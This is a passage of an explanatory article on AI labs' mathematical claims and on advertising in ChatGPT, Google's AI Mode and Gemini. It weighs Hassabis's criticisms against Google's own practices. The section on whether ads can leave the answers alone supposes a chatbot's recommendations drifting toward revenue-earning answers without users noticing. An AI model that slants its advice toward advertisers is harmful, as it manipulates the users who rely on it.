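Less than three months after Weil's claim, OpenAI's models did on a small scale what he had said they had already done. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. The problem was minor, and the solution used known methods. Other proofs from that month, like Barreto's Christmas proof, turned out not to be new. Problem 397, for example, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the Olympiad.

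OpenAI changed mathematicians' minds with a result it announced on 20 May, a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this maximum grows only barely faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians agreed, but an unreleased OpenAI model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to find arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Within weeks human mathematicians had improved on the result, and Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

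OpenAI also announced this result very differently. It published a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed whether the proof was correct and how much it mattered, and gave a simpler version of the argument. That is close to what Hassabis had asked for, although nothing shows that his criticism was the reason. (One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI.)

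In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer had checked it, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word that it was valid, and the dispute moved to credit. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A computer check can't establish whose idea a proof was. Credit had also been a problem in October 2025, when OpenAI's staff presented other people's solutions as the model's.

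Weil's post remains wrong despite these results. He said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, and it had solved none of them. The later proofs do weaken some readers' broader conclusion that language models could only look things up.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, raised a different objection. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. A lab could make only true claims, as Hassabis had asked, and still do the damage the medallists describe. Their objection also covers Google, whose researchers ran Gemini on hundreds of problems from Bloom's list.

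There are already signs of that damage. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and no human has read or will read. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI solves them. Others are enjoying themselves more than ever. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, says he simplifies and generalizes proofs from AI models, which is a way to regain the understanding.

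### Google's own hype

Google also has a history of overselling its AI. In December 2023 it promoted the first Gemini models with a video in which the AI appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw in real time. Google had actually prompted the model with still images and typed text, and had shortened its answers. The video is Google's closest match to the Erdős posts, because both gave a false impression of something a model had already done. In one respect the video was worse, because Google edited it deliberately.

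Critics have also objected to Hassabis's forecasts. He closed the keynote at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by suggesting that people would look back on this time as the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. He also presented a set of research tools with the ambition of "one day solving all disease". Bonifield was critical of such grandiose language from technology executives in *Demis Hassabis claims we're at the 'foothills of the singularity'*. Digital Today's report of the speech, *Google DeepMind CEO says world at start of singularity, renews AGI vision* (2026), is dated 19 May. OpenAI published its unit distance result, with the nine mathematicians' assessments, the next day.

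Hassabis has talked elsewhere about humanity using AI to reach the stars. Forecasts like this differ from Weil's claim because they don't announce a result, and Hassabis usually qualifies them with an "if" or a "hopefully". But they raise expectations and attract money as a false result does, and nobody can show that they are wrong until years later. They fit poorly with his demand that people be careful about what they claim for AI.

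In 2026 Hassabis said that Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs that underpin the modern AI industry, a claim that AI科技大本营 put in its headline. Google's researchers did invent the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT and most other chatbots run, so a claim to a large share is easy to defend. But the percentage depends on which breakthroughs are counted and how credit for each is divided, and another lab could choose a list that favored its own work.

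## Advertising in chatbots

Hassabis was much gentler about ads in ChatGPT than about the Erdős posts.

### What OpenAI announced

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI said it would start testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States within weeks. Under the plan described in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), adults would see ads if they used the free version or ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription that launched in the US the same day. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans would not see ads. An ad would appear at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. One of OpenAI's mock-ups shows a labelled ad for hot sauce below recipes for a Mexican dinner party.

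OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for the time people spend in the app. During the test it would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics.

OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, but it said that the current conversation would determine which ad appeared, so its own system would still read the conversation. Tech-ish's *DeepMind CEO confirms Google has no plans for ads in Gemini* (2026) misread the promise as meaning that OpenAI would not use private conversations for targeting.

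That system has since become more elaborate. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, the system may also draw on a user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI had hinted at this in its January announcement by telling users they could turn off personalisation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation, runs an auction and serves the ad.

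### What Hassabis said in Davos

Hassabis discussed the plan in two interviews on successive days, and some outlets have mixed them up. On Tuesday 20 January he spoke to Alex Heath, who runs the newsletter Sources. Heath (2026) quotes him in *Google's AI boss* as finding it "interesting" that OpenAI had done this so early and adding, "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." The next day he told Ina Fried of Axios that he was "a little bit surprised". Tom's Guide's *It's interesting they've gone for that so early* has the revenue remark in its headline but names only Axios, so a reader would look for it in the wrong interview. 9to5Google correctly credits the remark to Heath's interview.

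Hassabis's revenue remark was a polite jab, as was his comment to Axios that Google felt no pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions like that". His other comments were milder than the coverage suggested. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO 'Surprised' OpenAI Introduced Ads In ChatGPT, Issues Warning* quotes his Axios comments more fully, including his statements that there is "nothing wrong with ads" and that they can be useful "if done well". The warning in NDTV's headline was largely a question: "You want to have trust in your assistant, so how does that work?"

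Hassabis was a little firmer with Heath. According to Tech-ish, he said that mixing ads with an assistant "could work" but that there were "many ways that could be done badly". He did not accuse OpenAI, whose ads had not yet launched, of doing it badly.

Hassabis was probably right about the revenue. NDTV notes that OpenAI was losing more money than it made, and that most of its 800 million users paid nothing. Google's advertising was in effect already paying for Gemini, which had no ads. Tech-ish puts Google's advertising revenue at about $74 billion in a single quarter, compared with roughly $5 billion in total revenue for OpenAI in the fourth quarter of 2025.

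### Search and assistants

Hassabis argues that an assistant should work for the person using it. Advertisers pay to change what that person buys, so if the company behind the assistant takes their money, the user has reason to wonder whether a recommendation serves them or the advertiser. Hassabis told Heath that people would want to know that an assistant's recommendations were "genuinely good for you and unbiased and untainted". He had in mind an assistant that knows a lot about its user, which makes the problem worse because that knowledge would help it persuade them.

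Google sells search ads, so Hassabis had to explain how search differs from an assistant. According to Axios's summary, he argued that search starts from the user's clear intention, while an assistant is meant to act on the user's behalf.

The two properties can coexist. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a laptop under $1,000 with a good keyboard states what they want at least as clearly as somebody who types "cheap laptop" into a search box. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on OpenAI's advertising projections, points out that Google and Meta have had to infer much of what their users want, whereas chatbot users often just say it. OpenAI sells its ads on this basis, telling advertisers in its August announcement that people come to ChatGPT with "clear goals" and explain their constraints. If a user's clear intention makes an ad acceptable, many of ChatGPT's ads are acceptable too.

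How people use the answer is a better basis for the distinction. Tom's Guide observes that people expect sponsored links on a page of search results, but a chatbot gives a single response that feels more personal. People who ask an assistant leave it some of the comparing they would have to do themselves with a page of links, and they will leave it more once assistants routinely book and buy things.

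Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, thinks this difference is small. In Semafor's *OpenAI’s $100 billion ad bet*, he says that only the user interface has changed, from a list of blue links to paragraphs, and that the search advertising model "totally works". He has an interest in saying so, because Yahoo has its own plans for AI advertising. The change in interface may matter a lot if people check a paragraph less carefully than a list.

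### Google's ads in AI Mode

AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, is the hardest case for Hassabis's distinction. A user asks a question in ordinary language, gets a written answer with recommendations, and can then ask for something more specific. Google was testing ads in AI Mode before Hassabis spoke in Davos.

Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October 2026 Google was extending the ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria, and introducing them in follow-up questions in the US. A user who asks about laptops and then asks for only those under $1,000 might see results labeled "Sponsored" after the second request. Google says that searches in AI Mode are on average three times as long as traditional ones, which gives it more context for choosing an ad, and that people click on these ads about as often as on regular product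 results. That click rate is good for advertisers, but it doesn't show whether the ads help users choose better products.

Helping someone narrow down a purchase over several messages is what an assistant does. AI Mode is also gaining access to the kind of personal information an assistant would have, which weakens one distinction Google could draw between the two. An optional feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Google's AI draw on a user's Gmail and photos. Google does not use this data to target ads by default, but Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search Could Be* (2026) describes an October change to the privacy policy under which Google could use information people share through the feature to personalise ads. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company Middle East that email is especially valuable for this because it reveals travel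 plans, purchases and life events. Lai expects consumers to ask where personalisation ends and advertising begins.

Hassabis ran DeepMind, not Search, and follow-up ads came nine months after his remarks, so he may well have believed in the distinction when he drew it. But Google now puts labelled ads into conversations, much as OpenAI does, so it can't consistently claim that such ads corrupt a conversation. The remaining distinction is between two Google products, only one of which has ads.

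### Whether ads can leave the answers alone

Hassabis worried that advertising could bias a chatbot's recommendations. OpenAI has promised that advertisers cannot buy recommendations, so the two agree that this would be wrong but differ on how easily a company that depends on advertising can avoid it.

OpenAI could keep its promise and still face a conflict of interest. If a user asks whether to replace a two-year-old phone, the most helpful answer may be to keep it, but that answer leaves less room for a phone ad than a comparison of new models would. OpenAI could therefore earn more from the comparison even if no advertiser influenced the answer. If the company ever trained or adjusted ChatGPT with revenue in mind, then even if no one intended it, the answers could gradually shift toward those that earn more.

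There is little public evidence that this hasn't happened. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust had "remained strong", but it gave no figures either time. Trust is also the wrong measure of subtle bias, because people who don't notice that an answer has changed will go on trusting it.

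Two comparisons would be more informative. Researchers could repeatedly ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and see whether it recommends different products. OpenAI could also randomly assign users to see ads or not, and compare what they buy and how satisfied they are a month later. Neither of OpenAI's statements describes such a comparison.

The incentive to blur the line will grow if OpenAI's plans work out. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that the company's annualised ad revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the latest figure, $3 billion, at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A run rate projects recent income over a full year, and this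 one followed Cyber Monday on 30 November, so the pre-holiday figure of $2 billion is probably safer.

Axios reported in April that OpenAI projects $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, with 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user per year. Even the Cyber Monday pace comes to only about $3 for each of the roughly one billion weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI would have to earn roughly twelve times as much from each user, whether by showing more ads, charging more for them or placing them closer to the moment of purchase. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentions exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers in ChatGPT. A native ad usually takes the form of the material around it, which in a chatbot is the answer.

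### The case for ads

Friar defended the decision on a panel in Davos on 21 January, the day Hassabis spoke to Axios. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI wants AGI to benefit everyone, not just the "humanity who can pay". She argued that the company needs a strong business model to bring AI to that many people. There is no sign that she was answering Hassabis. She was responding to a general complaint about ads in ChatGPT and didn't mention his point about trust.

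The argument for ads is good, but limited. Every chatbot answer costs money, and most ChatGPT users don't subscribe. Without ads or some other source of income, OpenAI would have to limit free use more tightly or rely on investors to cover the losses. Hassabis had partly conceded the point when he said that ads had funded much of the consumer internet.

The argument fits ChatGPT Go less well, because Go subscribers see ads even though they pay $8 a month. For them, the ads keep the subscription price down. A good reason for carrying ads also doesn't ensure that the answers will stay independent of them, which is what Hassabis had asked about.

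Anthropic opposed ads in chatbots much more firmly than Hassabis did. It said its chatbot Claude would stay free of ads, and it made OpenAI's move into advertising the focus of its first Super Bowl campaign (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*). Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ads they depicted. He also said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, a blunter version of Friar's argument.

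### Google's plans for Gemini

Google had put ads in other companies' chatbots well before OpenAI announced its own chatbot ads. PYMNTS's *Google Denies Report It Plans to Bring Ads to AI Chatbot Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report from May 2025 that Google was placing ads in conversations with chatbots from the startups iAsk and Liner.

On 8 December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported, citing advertising buyers, that Google had told clients it planned to bring ads to Gemini. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, denied the report within hours. PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout* quotes his post on X, in which he blamed "uninformed, anonymous sources" and said there were "no current plans" to change Gemini's ad-free status. Marketing professionals immediately noticed the word "current". Like Taylor's wording, Hassabis's "no plans"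 six weeks later did not rule out ads in the future.

By April 2026 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to ads in Gemini. He suggested that ad formats that worked in AI Mode could carry over, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

On 1 December the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, reported that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The director would develop models that combine clues from several messages to detect when a user may be looking to buy something, and match that user with advertisers' offers. The listing also calls for paid content to be safe and clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but did not change the description.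 A spokesperson declined to comment and pointed to the company's remarks from April.

| Product | Where ads appear | What the ad system can use | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | The current conversation and, with some settings, wider ChatGPT activity | In more than 40 countries by August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google's AI Mode | Beside the AI's recommendations and, in the US, in follow-up questions | The user's questions and, if the user connects them, Gmail and Photos | Expanding | Sood; Slashdot |
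| Gemini app | Not announced | Several messages in a chat, according to the job listing | Hiring; no launch date | Horne |

The listing is strong evidence that Google intends to put ads in Gemini, because companies don't usually hire a director to build something they have no plans for. It doesn't prove that Taylor or Hassabis misled anyone a year earlier, since plans change, and Google had watched OpenAI's ad business grow from nothing in the meantime. Google also had stronger motives of its own, because its core advertising business was growing more slowly by the third quarter of 2026, as Sood reports, and AI searches earn less than traditional ones, according to Dosi (2026) in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. The listing also doesn't show what Hassabis now thinks, because he had stepped down as chief executive in August.

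Google hasn't said when the ads might start, where in the app they would appear or whether paying subscribers would see them. It also hasn't said whether it would match OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers.
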